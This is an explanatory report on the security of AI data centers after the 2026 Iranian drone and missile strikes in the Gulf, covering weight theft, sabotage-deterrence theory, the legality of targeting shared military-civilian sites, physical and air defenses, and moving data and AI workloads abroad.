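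Soldiers who seize a working site, or a host government that takes it over, may be able to keep the machines running and force staff to give up their passwords. Encryption helps less then because GPUs have to decrypt weights to use them. Nvidia's recent chips can shield the weights from the rest of the machine, but only if the operator turns that feature on. The owner can also delete the keys from abroad, which makes the stored weights unreadable within seconds, but any machine already running the model has to lose power as well. An army that invaded across a land border or landed on an island could seize a site, whereas Iran had no way to seize a building in Abu Dhabi in 2026.

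No public report describes stolen weights at the damaged Amazon sites, but a theft could go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place. The most capable attackers may be able to steal weights without a war. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) concluded that withstanding the best-resourced states would take years of work and help from governments. Backups protect a model from missiles but slightly increase the risk of theft, because each one is another copy to guard.

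### Sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists expect rival powers to deliberately attack each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out this theory in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state close to building AI far more capable than people would threaten every other state, because it might use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and if every state expects this, none should try to build such AI.

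Sabotage could start with spying and covert tampering with training runs, then move to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally to physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the standoff already exists. They want to stabilize it by having governments agree on what each step means, building data centers away from cities, and letting rivals see enough to know nobody is racing ahead.

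The Gulf strikes are useful evidence, although Iran was not trying to stop a research project. They showed that a mid-sized power can disable a data center with cheap drones, but that doing so may achieve little, since most of Amazon's customers moved elsewhere.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, doubts that rivals could tell when to sabotage each other's AI projects. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but a training run that is about to produce a dangerous model may look like any other from outside, and a better method can speed it up without any new buildings. A state could therefore act too late for its threat to be of any benefit, or act too early and start an unnecessary conflict.

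Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticized the MAIM theory in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Mutual assured destruction prevents an attack by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on attacking first to stop something that may turn out to be harmless. The threat of a physical strike would be believable only if China's leaders seemed willing to bomb a data center in Texas and risk nuclear war.

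A defender of the theory can reply that most sabotage would be covert and deniable, and that a gigawatt site is impossible to hide. This reply is fair for cyberattacks but much less convincing for bombs. The theory also conflicts with ordinary security, because the precautions that keep thieves away from model weights also keep out saboteurs. A country that protects its models well therefore weakens the deterrent that is supposed to keep everyone safe.

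A rival might be more willing to attack a leading American project if it were in the Gulf, because it might expect a milder response to an attack in Abu Dhabi than to one in Texas.

### The legal test for a target

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, divides all objects into military objectives and civilian objects, and forbids attacks on civilian ones. The test comes from Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A military objective has to meet both of these conditions:

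- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Whether a commercial data center is a lawful target depends mostly on its use (what it does now) and purpose (what it is going to do). Klonowska and Schmitt think it is fairly easy to show that a data center contributes to military action, but harder to show that attacking it would bring a military advantage, because that advantage can't be speculative. They point out that an army's contract with Amazon doesn't make every Amazon building a target, since the particular building has to serve the military. On the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt has to treat the building as civilian.

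Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that the Indiana site could become a target if it were currently training a model that armed forces use in their operations, but that having trained an earlier version would not make it one.

Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified Additional Protocol I, while the UAE, Bahrain and China have. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the protocol itself doesn't govern Iran's strikes. But the same test is part of customary law, which binds all states and consists of rules they generally follow as legal obligations. According to another Just Security article, the International Court of Justice called the distinction between civilian and military targets a "cardinal principle" of the law.

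Governments accept the definition but interpret it differently. The Pentagon's legal manual interprets "military action" broadly enough to include industries that pay for a war, and the United States bombed the Islamic State group's oil trucks on that basis. Most other governments reject this interpretation. If Iran adopted it, it could argue that an American company's Gulf data centers are targets because of the revenue they generate.

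### Banks and an army in one building

Suppose an army rents 300 of a site's 10,000 servers to process drone images, and banks, shops and a hospital use the rest. The images contribute to military action. If the army needs them for a current operation, disabling the servers also offers a definite advantage. A backup elsewhere makes that advantage smaller but, according to UNIDIR and to Klonowska and Schmitt, it is still definite. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague told The Intercept that, on the dominant view, the entire building can then become a military objective.

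Even when military use makes a data center a lawful target, an attack on it can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precaution requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

The United States and Israel disagree with the International Committee of the Red Cross about what counts as harm inside the building. Klonowska and Schmitt's account of the two views gives these results for the example:

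| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the 9,700 civilian servers | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Patients who die because the hospital's systems fail | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Customers who can't check their bank balance | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Permanent loss of civilian files | Doesn't count | Disputed, because lawyers disagree on whether data is an object |

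American companies' data centers would therefore have less protection under the American view than under the Red Cross view. The dispute over data also has practical consequences now that AWS has told some customers that their files are permanently lost.

In the Red Cross's view, the attacker must also consider less destructive methods, such as a cyberattack on the army's servers or a strike on the one hall that holds them. Missiles and drones can rarely be that selective, and much of the legal disagreement about shared data centers is over what this implies. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers (2026) of Queen's University Belfast, gives it as a reason why a physical attack on a shared site may be indiscriminate, and so unlawful. Under the American and Israeli view, the same fact makes the building a single target.

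### Iran's justification

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attacks on the Amazon data centers, citing the sites' support for American military and intelligence networks, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes in the Middle East War* (Abuwasel, 2026).

Reports differ on the reason Iranian state television gave for the attack. Klonowska and Schmitt quote it as saying that the Guards attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy activities, whereas The Intercept describes the aim as highlighting that role. If "identify" is the right translation, Iran came close to admitting that it didn't know what the buildings did, which an attacker is legally required to establish before it strikes.

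Moffet and Travers call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes because no public information supports Iran's claim. Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) more cautiously finds a serious case for attacking a data center that materially supports intelligence processing, planning or AI-assisted targeting, but says the public record doesn't show that the Amazon buildings did so.

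Kalpouzos comes closest to Iran's position, since he told The Intercept that a data center supporting JWCC is a legitimate target, but nobody has shown that the Gulf buildings supported it. None of these scholars argues that the strikes were lawful on the known facts. The presumption of civilian status also counts against Iran, so the two direct hits in the UAE look unlawful unless Iran had evidence it has not published.

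Iran presented its July strike in Bahrain partly as retaliation. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, but lawyers disagree about whether customary law does. Even where the law allows reprisals, they must be a last resort, meant to make the enemy obey the law again.

The same rules apply to attacks on Iran. Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. They think these strikes may also have been indiscriminate, but they lack the facts to be sure.

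Boulanin thinks the UAE could bring a legal case, but it would be hard to find a court to hear it. Iran, the UAE and Bahrain have not joined the International Criminal Court, and the International Court of Justice can generally hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority.

Data center workers also face legal uncertainty. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and UNIDIR leaves open whether running a shared data center could count. Companies have good reason to settle this before they send engineers to maintain servers for an army at war.

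### Why shared sites attract attacks

Outsiders can't see what runs inside a data center, so a government that wants to hit one for economic reasons can claim that an army uses it, and nobody can quickly disprove the claim. Even the operator may not know whether the claim is true. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says cloud systems are often opaque to the companies that run them, and The Intercept has reported that Google executives worried they couldn't tell how Israel's military was using their cloud.

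Sharing data centers between military and civilian users also gives an attacker more to gain, because one missile can hurt both an army and an economy. Sharing can also draw in countries that are not fighting. UNIDIR warns that an army's cloud computing may run in neutral states, so an enemy may feel compelled to strike far from the battlefield.

Responsible Statecraft argues that Washington endangered Gulf data centers by making them serve the American military as well as civilians. Public evidence doesn't establish that the buildings Iran hit served the military. But an attacker only has to suspect military use, which was easy when Amazon was openly selling cloud services to the Pentagon.

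### What separating military work would achieve

The law also puts a duty on the defending side. States have to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, and Moffet and Travers argue that this means physically separating civilian data centers from military ones. Klonowska and Schmitt describe less drastic options too:

- An army can use its own data centers. South Korea has one for defense documents, and North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services.
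- It can rent equipment that stands apart from civilian servers, such as the self-contained modules Amazon makes for the Pentagon.
- If it has to share, it can avoid sites that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records.

Armies have reasons to resist moving to separate military data centers. Israel argues that the big cloud companies offer computing power and storage that state data centers can't match. A separate military site is also easier for an enemy to identify and clearly lawful to attack. Sharing data centers with civilian customers gives an army some protection, and Moffet and Travers ask whether this amounts to using the population as a "digital shield."

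The first step is to find out which data centers serve both military and civilian users. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wants Canberra to map which defense and intelligence work depends on foreign-owned commercial sites. Lawfare advises companies to separate military from civilian infrastructure where they can and to tell others which operations are civilian. SMEX, a digital rights group, thinks data centers should not be lawful targets, but it also wants governments, operators and tenants to take precautions to keep the centers from becoming targets.

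Housing military and civilian computing in separate data centers would keep a hospital's records out of a building that an enemy may lawfully bomb. It would also make a false claim of military use easier to rebut. It would help most against an attacker that cares about the law, or at least about its reputation.

It would do much less about Iran's latest threats, which are aimed at American wealth. Those threats are also hard to defend legally because the sites are still under construction. A half-built data center does not yet serve an army, so Iran could justify attacking one only by showing that military use was almost certain to follow.

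## Can data centers be defended against drones and missiles?

Owners and host governments are turning to physical defenses because legal protection does not stop missiles. Fairly cheap measures can protect a data center from a few slow drones, but at least one drone from a large salvo will probably get through. Only a government's air defenses can stop a ballistic missile.

### The UAE's redesign

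In September 2026, six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising its 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to The Straits Times. Emirati officials began the review soon after Iran's first strikes. Four of the six said the campus, originally a single site near Abu Dhabi, would probably become a network of data centers across the country.

Three sources said the new design would include interceptors for drones and missiles, along with jamming equipment. Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. Officials were also considering building some data centers underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

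Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a new master plan, or how the changes would affect cost and timing. The first phase, Stargate UAE, was going ahead with some added protection against air attack, so the larger changes would apply to the capacity built after it. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This is consistent with the sources' accounts, because builders can keep the first phase on schedule while planners redraw the rest. In late October EnterpriseAM still described the plan as unfinished. G42 and Humain had both promised to harden their sites but had not said how.

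### Nets, tents and jammers

Iran's Shahed-136 drone weighs about 200 kilograms, carries a 50-kilogram warhead and flies at about 180 kilometers an hour. Its propeller is exposed at the back, and it cannot see a cable in its path. Roberts (2026) argues in *Fences Not F-35s* that cables or steel mesh above a target would break a wing, foul the propeller or set off the warhead early. British barrage balloons trailing steel cables stopped more than 200 German V-1 flying bombs in the Second World War. A Saudi company already sells mesh that it rates for drones flying at up to 250 kilometers an hour.

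A net over a data center only turns a direct hit into a near miss, because a warhead that explodes 15 meters above a chiller still hits it with fragments. A near miss disabled an Amazon zone in Bahrain. Nets also don't stop ballistic missiles, which arrive at several times the speed of sound.

Anti-drone nets only have to cover the equipment whose loss would stop the site, mainly the chillers, transformers and generators that stand in the open. Air passes through the mesh, so the chillers can keep working underneath. Nets cannot cover a whole campus. The largest data centers span more than 7 million square feet (650,000 square meters), according to ORF Middle East, a think tank in Dubai.

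Hiding equipment is cheaper still. *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure*, guidance issued in early 2026 by the Pentagon's Joint Interagency Task Force 401, shows a tent concealing a data center's backup generators and recommends using decoys. A tent won't stop a blast, but it makes it harder to choose an aim point from a satellite photograph. The War Zone's *Hardened Structures, Nets For Drone Defense Front And Center* notes that American military officials had doubted for years that such passive protection was worth the money.

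Jammers block or fake the satellite signals that drones use to navigate. Roberts reports that Ukraine has diverted about 40 percent of Shaheds this way in large attacks, at almost no cost per drone once the equipment is in place. Jamming is becoming less effective as Russia fits its Shaheds with cameras that recognize the ground below, and Iran is probably learning from Russia. Some Russian drones trail a fiber-optic control cable, which can't be jammed. These cables are too short to cross the Gulf, but a team already inside the UAE could use one.

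Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* cites security companies' estimates that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million a site, and that counter-drone systems cost from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to the low millions. These companies benefit from the fear of attack, but the sums are tiny compared with the cost of an AI campus. Total security spending can reach 5 percent of construction costs. For a one-gigawatt site in the UAE, that would be about $550 million, or roughly 1 percent of the total cost including chips. If that spending halved the $200 million expected yearly loss in the earlier example of a 2 percent risk, it would pay for itself in five and a half years, about as long as the first set of chips would last.

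### Walls, spare parts and duplicate equipment

Even before the war, some data centers had blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry, mostly because of car bombs. Thick concrete walls help against fragments, falling debris and near misses, but they don't reliably stop a ballistic missile with a warhead of several hundred kilograms. They also can't enclose chillers or generators, which need outside air.

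Walls inside the building may matter as much. Dividing it into separate fire compartments and putting out fires with gas instead of water could prevent the kind of damage that firefighting did to Amazon's UAE sites. Atalan's list of protections for Gulf data centers includes better fire suppression and hardened power and cooling.

Data centers install spare equipment to cover ordinary breakdowns. One that needs ten chillers might install eleven or twelve, which is enough to cover a broken pump but not a drone strike that wrecks four adjacent chillers. To survive a hit like that, it would need a complete second set of power and cooling equipment some distance from the first, with separate pipes and cables. This equipment makes up more than half the construction cost of a typical data center, so a second set for a one-gigawatt site could cost more than $5 billion. A site that mainly trains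 models might reasonably do without one.

Spare parts cost much less, but they shorten an outage rather than prevent it. EnterpriseAM lists them among the ways to recover quickly. Large transformers can take two years or more to arrive, so a spare stored away from the data center could save a site from a very long shutdown.

### Shooting them down

Roberts describes a range of weapons, most of which cost far less than the missiles that Gulf states have relied on:

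| Weapon | Approximate cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Machine gun with a computer-assisted sight | $10,000–15,000 for the sight, then a few dollars of ammunition per target | Very short range |
| Armed helicopter | A few hundred dollars of ammunition per target, plus flying time | Needs crews on constant alert, including at night |
| Interceptor drone | $2,000–4,000 for a Ukrainian model, $15,000 for an American one | Jamming may cut its control link |
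| 35-millimeter gun | About €4,000 per target | Few guns are available |
| Patriot missile | About $4 million | Scarce and slow to make |
| THAAD missile | $12–13 million | About 96 made a year |

Of these defenses, only Patriot and THAAD can stop a ballistic missile. Patriot intercepts missiles in the last stage of their flight, while THAAD, a longer-range American system, hits them higher up. Gulf forces often fired Patriots at drones early in the war, although cheaper weapons would have worked. The UAE later used helicopters against Shaheds too. The drones must cross open water to reach the UAE, which gives helicopter crews time to take off.

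Private companies mostly can't use these weapons. Forbes reports that in the United States, only certain government agencies may jam or shoot down drones. The rules in the Middle East are looser, but cloud companies still can't buy Patriot batteries.

### Twenty drones against one data center

Suppose 20 Shahed drones fly at one data center, and its defenses have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one. On average, two drones (20 × 0.1) get through. The chance of stopping all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so at least one gets through about 88 percent of the time.

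The table gives the chance that at least one drone gets through:

| Chance of stopping each drone | 5 drones | 20 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 41% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any hit below 10 percent in a 20-drone attack, the defenders would have to stop 99.5 percent of the drones. Adding cheap layers is usually easier than perfecting one. If a jammer diverts 40 percent of the drones, the main defense stops 90 percent of the rest, and nets catch half of those that get through, 3 percent reach the equipment. Compared with the main defense alone, the average number of hits falls from 2 to 0.6, and the chance of at least one falls from 88 to 46 percent.

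These figures assume that each drone's chance of getting through is independent of the others', which is probably optimistic. Drones that arrive together can overwhelm the guns, and drones with cameras could all be unaffected by the jammer.

The price difference favors the attacker when the defender uses Patriot missiles. At $35,000 each, 20 Shahed drones cost $700,000. Firing two Patriots at each drone would cost $160 million, about 230 times as much. Using 35-millimeter guns against the same drones would cost about €80,000.

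A defender should also consider what the drone would destroy. Two Patriots cost $8 million, while a drone that burned 14 racks of the newest GPUs would destroy about $42 million of equipment. Roberts accepts that firing expensive missiles to protect valuable targets can make sense, but he worries more about how fast each side can make its weapons. Replacing the 40 Patriots in this example would take more than three weeks of factory output, while Iran can build hundreds of Shaheds in a week.

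### How well did Gulf defenses work?

By March 10, the UAE's defense ministry had detected 1,475 Iranian drones and intercepted 1,385, or 94 percent, according to Aletihad (2026), an Emirati newspaper. At that rate, 20 drones aimed at one site would have a 71 percent chance of getting at least one through. The ministry also counted 262 ballistic missiles, of which it destroyed 241, while 19 fell into the sea and 2 struck land.

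Defence Leaders reported slightly earlier ministry figures of 1,359 interceptions out of 1,440 drones. Between the two counts, 35 more drones came and 9 fell in the country, so the interception rate for that batch was 74 percent. The batch is small, but it shows how far results could vary around the 94 percent average.

After March 10 the ministry stopped reporting how many missiles it had intercepted and how many had landed (Binnie 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). In *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, Fainberg and Fadlon report interception rates above 95 percent up to the April 8 ceasefire, but they warn that wartime censorship makes the figures hard to verify. Soliman's count for Iran's launches through May 6 gives rates of about 95 percent for drones and 93 percent for ballistic missiles.

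A country's overall hit rate is a poor guide to the safety of one building, because air defenses concentrate on military bases and cities. Roberts reports that Iran's launches fell by more than 90 percent after the opening week while its hit rate rose. Launches may have fallen because American and Israeli strikes left Iran with fewer weapons, or because Iran was saving them to wear down the defenders' stocks. Iran also turned to less defended targets such as hotels and ports. A data center without its own defenses would have been a similar target, so its risk per drone was probably well above the national average.

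### Running out of interceptors

Roberts reports that defenders used more than 1,000 of the region's estimated 1,800 to 2,300 Patriot interceptors in the first ten days. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Washington think tank JINSA estimated early in the war that Bahrain might have used 87 percent of its Patriots, the UAE and Kuwait about 75 percent each, and Qatar 40 percent. In March, the United States approved an $8.46 billion emergency arms package for the UAE that included THAAD and counter-drone equipment.

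American interceptor stocks are low too. By late July the United States had between 759 and 827 Patriots left, about a third of its prewar number, according to CSIS estimates in Stars and Stripes (2026). THAAD missiles had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278. The Pentagon received only 172 Patriots in fiscal 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026), and CSIS predicted in May that stocks would not recover until 2029. That prediction assumed the war would not resume, but fighting intensified again in July.

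Chris Park of CSIS warns in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that shortages may force the United States and its partners to take more risks. They might fire one interceptor at each target instead of two. If each Patriot interceptor hits 80 percent of the time, that would lower the share of missiles stopped from 96 percent to 80 percent. They might also leave some places undefended, and a data center would compete for protection with air bases, cities and the plants that supply drinking water.

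### Splitting the campus

Spreading 5 gigawatts over five sites would limit how much capacity each drone could shut down, though it would not reduce the number of drones that get through. Two drones that hit the main substation of a single campus might stop most of it, but they could stop at most two of five separate sites, or 2 gigawatts. A single campus can get part of this advantage if each building has its own transformers and chillers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that other Gulf governments may also spread their data centers over more sites.

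Dispersal suits inference better than training, because sites that train a model together have to combine their results after every step. For a model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each, that means sending 2 terabytes between sites. This would take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, leaving the chips waiting most of the time, but a tolerable 1.6 seconds over a 10-terabit-per-second link. Google has already trained a large model across several data centers, but a dispersed campus would need very fast fiber between its sites, and damage to one site or cable could pause a training run at all of them.

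Each extra site also needs its own grid connection, backup power, cooling and guards, and is one more place for officials to check for missing chips. Spreading out sites makes air defense harder too, because a Patriot battery can defend an area only a few tens of kilometers wide against ballistic missiles. A battery and its missiles cost roughly $1 billion, so five would add about 2 percent to the $250 billion cost of 5 gigawatts of data centers, including chips. Abu Dhabi could afford that, but it would have more trouble getting five batteries and trained crews while other countries are waiting for theirs.

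Spreading data centers across separate sites would not keep them secret. The Lowy Institute observes that they need so much power and water that outsiders can find even undisclosed ones. Iran's April video about Stargate UAE included a map captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public at the time, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters.

### Underground and inside mountains

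An underground data center built to survive a nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 a square foot in the United States, according to Larry Hall, who sells bunkers in Kansas (Jones 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). That is about twice the cost of building above ground, and construction would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary data center.

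OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 4 million square feet for 1.2 gigawatts. Burying a site that size, at an extra $1,000 a square foot, would add about $4 billion, or less than 10 percent of its total cost, including chips. A building meant to survive drones would need less concrete than a nuclear bunker, so the added cost could be lower, though Hall says difficult terrain can make building in the Middle East more expensive. Delays may matter more than construction costs, since opening a gigawatt a year late would put off about $13 billion in revenue.

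Building a data center underground would do much more to protect the chips than to keep the service running. An underground site still needs chillers on the surface or large shafts to the outside air to get rid of its heat. An attacker who destroyed them could shut the site down without damaging a single GPU. The owner would keep about four-fifths of the site's value, but customers would lose the service until repairs were done.

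Another drawback of mountain sites in the UAE is that they are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. The country is mostly flat, and its mountains are in the north and northeast, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Each 100 kilometers cut from a Shahed's flight shortens the warning time by about half an hour. This matters little for a small military site under deep rock, but it matters much more for chillers outside the tunnel. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the UAE is also considering moving parts of Dubai's new airport underground.

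### How oil and water plants compare

Gulf states have been defending oil plants from air attack for decades, with mixed results. On September 14, 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Aramco's processing plant at Abqaiq and its Khurais oil field. The Houthis claimed the attack, while Washington and Riyadh blamed Iran. Saudi Arabia had Patriot air defenses, but the weapons flew too low for them. ORF Middle East argues that Iran exploited the same gaps in 2026 by using cheap weapons against expensive defenses and flying slow drones below the radar.

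Aramco restored its output less than three weeks after the attack on Abqaiq. It supplied customers from storage, raised production at other fields, and repaired or bypassed the damaged units. By contrast, the two gas production lines that Iran hit at Ras Laffan in 2026 will probably be out until 2029. Abqaiq recovered faster because it had many similar units side by side, so the undamaged ones could take over, while a wrecked gas line has no quick substitute. A data center with separate sets of chillers and transformers, and spares in storage, could recover more like Abqaiq.

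Most Gulf cities get their drinking water from desalinated seawater, but water companies can also draw on storage. Abu Dhabi keeps about 26 million cubic meters underground at Liwa, enough for a million people for about three months. Roberts suggests protecting only the parts of a desalination plant whose failure would stop everything else, such as the intake pumps. The same approach would work at a data center.

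Atalan wants Gulf governments to treat AI campuses, cable landing stations and the power systems that serve them as one class of critical infrastructure, like ports and energy terminals. That status would bring security standards, emergency plans and closer contact with air defense commanders. It would not add interceptors, and if commanders had to choose, they would be right to defend a city's water supply before its data centers.

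### Who should pay, and should guarantees come with chips?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM that there are many ways to harden a data center, but they are expensive and make the economics of building in the Gulf "more uncertain." Before the war, he opposed building American AI data centers there. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, better defenses could still be cheaper and faster than starting again somewhere less favorable.

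Companies can pay for nets, walls and spare parts, but missile defense is a job for governments, and Gulf states already buy missile defenses. Amazon reportedly asked the UAE and Bahrain for stronger defenses after the strikes, according to Statement's *Middle East*, which draws on CNBC. Gulf states have also shared the cost of a war before, paying about $36 billion of the $61 billion the United States spent on the 1991 war over Kuwait.

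In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding of CSIS argues that technology companies have guards but no air defenses, so the United States should declare that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on itself. She recommends leaving it vague which companies count and answering the first test of that policy with "decisive force." She also wants the government to share more intelligence with these companies and to consider acting as a backup insurer.

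In *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf’s AI Boom*, an April 2026 article in Foreign Policy, Atalan predicts that AI deals will increasingly include security guarantees, defense cooperation and tighter political conditions. The July chip rule fits part of this forecast, since the Commerce Department cited the UAE's help in the war as a reason for looser controls. But an export rule can't commit American forces to defend data centers.

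Guarantees could also make the problem worse. If Responsible Statecraft is right that American policy turned the data centers into targets, a formal guarantee would tie them even more closely to one side. Just Security criticizes the chip rule for encouraging companies to build "within easy range of drone and missile strikes." A guarantee would encourage this further, because companies would choose the location while taxpayers and soldiers bore much of the risk. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that whether a site's exposure to attack should affect its access to chips is "a valid point of argument and debate."

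Qatar's experience suggests that a security guarantee alone might not deter Iran. In September 2025, President Trump signed an order stating that the United States would regard an attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to American security. Less than six months later, Iran hit Ras Laffan. The United States was already bombing Iran by then, so the threat of American retaliation was a weak deterrent. A guarantee might work better against a limited strike in peacetime, when Iran would still have something to lose.

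The UAE would probably gain more from an American promise of interceptors than from one of retaliation. But American interceptor stocks are so low that the United States could keep that promise only by making other buyers, including Taiwan, wait longer.

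## Can data and services be moved out of reach?

Data is fairly easy to move out of a war zone if its owner starts before the attack. Ordinary online services can move too if someone has prepared a second site. Large AI services are much harder to move because they need thousands of GPUs at the new site. Anything moved abroad also depends on the cables connecting it to the home country.

### What a switch to another country takes

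Suppose a bank in Dubai wants servers in Frankfurt to take over its payment app if every data center in the UAE fails. It can't rely on availability zones inside the UAE, since one war can disable several of them.

The bank first needs a current copy of its data in Frankfurt, about 4,800 kilometers away. A signal through fiber takes at least 48 milliseconds to make the round trip, so waiting for Frankfurt to confirm every change would slow each payment. Most companies let the distant copy run slightly behind instead. At 100 payments a second, a copy five seconds behind would be missing 500 payments if the Dubai site failed, and staff would have to reconstruct them from other banks' records.

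The bank also needs servers in Frankfurt, working cables to reach them, and its regulator's permission to send customer data to Germany. Finally, it needs software that detects the failure, selects which copy is now the primary one, and directs customers' phones to it.

Databases such as MongoDB's keep several copies of the data, and one copy can accept changes only while a majority of the copies can reach each other. A customer with one copy in each of Amazon's three UAE zones could lose any single zone and keep running. When two zones failed in March, the remaining copy had no majority, so the database could stop accepting changes even though the data had survived. The remedies MongoDB offered on March 2 included adding voting copies in another region.

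### Who recovered in 2026

Customers without a copy of their data in another region had to move it while the systems they needed to do so were partly broken. When AWS told its UAE customers on March 2 to move important data out, transfers in and out of its file storage were failing at high rates and its management tools were disrupted, according to The Stack.

Backups could also expire. Backup systems routinely delete old copies on a schedule, so a customer who couldn't make a new backup risked losing the last good one. MongoDB advised customers to extend the expiry dates.

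By September, most UAE customers had re-established their operations elsewhere, "by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible," in the AWS notice quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. AWS has an interest in stressing this and gave no numbers, but it also admitted what it couldn't recover. The outcome depended on where customers had kept their copies:

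| Copies kept in | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| One zone | Lost if it was the first zone Iran hit; AWS was still working on the other two in September | Lost, unless the customer copied the data out before the April failure |
| Several zones of the region | AWS was still restoring some services in September | Lost, unless the customer copied the data out before the April failure |
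| Another region as well | Kept | Kept |

A Bahraini customer who kept copies in several zones could therefore lose every copy by waiting for repairs instead of acting on the March warning.

### Why AI services are harder to move

A small AI service is no harder to move than a website. TAMM, Abu Dhabi's government app, handles about 27,000 transactions a day. If they all arrived within ten hours and each took a language model 20 seconds, the model would serve about 15 people at a time, which a single server with eight GPUs could handle.

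The work of a 100-megawatt inference site would be harder to move. At the ratio of GPUs to power in du's Dubai cluster, the site would hold about 78,000 GPUs, and EnterpriseAM's *How it works* reports that delivery of advanced GPUs can take up to 18 months. Since no company keeps that many idle, the owner would have to interrupt other work or switch to a smaller model, which needs fewer GPUs but gives worse answers.

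The spare GPUs also have to be joined by very fast links. A one-terabyte model needs more than three times the memory of one Nvidia GB300 chip, so it has to run on several GPUs at once, and chips scattered around a cloud company's network won't work. Moving the weights is less of a problem, since the owner can store a copy abroad in advance.

An interrupted training run has to restart from its last saved state. Suppose a 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs loses its site on day 60, and the newest copy abroad is a day old. If the developer can find only 25,000 GPUs elsewhere, the remaining 31 days of work will take at least 124 days. Repeating the lost day of work accounts for only four of those days, and the shortage of chips accounts for most of the rest.

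### Laws that keep data at home

Gulf states usually require banks to keep customer data inside the country, though Informa Connect notes that the details vary by country and sector. International banks complain that they have to duplicate their systems across the region, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Such rules help a state keep its citizens' records away from foreign courts and intelligence agencies, but they also keep every copy within range of the same missiles.

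Soon after the strikes, the UAE's central bank relaxed its rule by issuing short-term "no-objection certificates" that let banks move some data to foreign data centers, Semafor reported on March 10. No other Gulf state had made a similar change by then. Banking executives told Unlock Blockchain that the central bank was approving backup sites abroad case by case and had not changed its policy permanently.

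A certificate issued after an attack helps only a bank that can still read its data, so it would not have helped a bank whose records were all in the first zone Iran hit. In September the central bank set tougher rules on outages and business continuity, including a four-hour limit for reporting major disruptions (Rasheed, 2026, *UAE Central Bank Redraws Operational Risk Management Rules for Financial Sector*). Prompt reporting is useful, but it doesn't give a bank somewhere to move its data and services.

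Encryption removes much of the conflict between storing copies abroad and keeping them private. A government can send an encrypted copy abroad and keep the key, so the host can't read the files. The key must also survive the war, so the government needs a second copy of it outside the capital. As with model weights, encryption helps much less when computers abroad have to use the data.

### Ukraine in 2022

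Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine required government data to stay inside the country. The invasion showed that "our data center is a potential target," deputy digital minister Vitalii Balashov said, according to Antena 3's Romanian summary of *Politico*'s reporting. He called moving data out of the danger zone one of the best and cheapest ways to protect it.

According to Microsoft's 2022 account of the cyberwar, the legal change came a week before the invasion, and within ten weeks officials had moved many of the central government's most important systems to the cloud, hosted in data centers across Europe. Microsoft sells cloud services, so it had a commercial reason to tell this story. It did not say how much damage the Russian missile aimed at a government data center had done.

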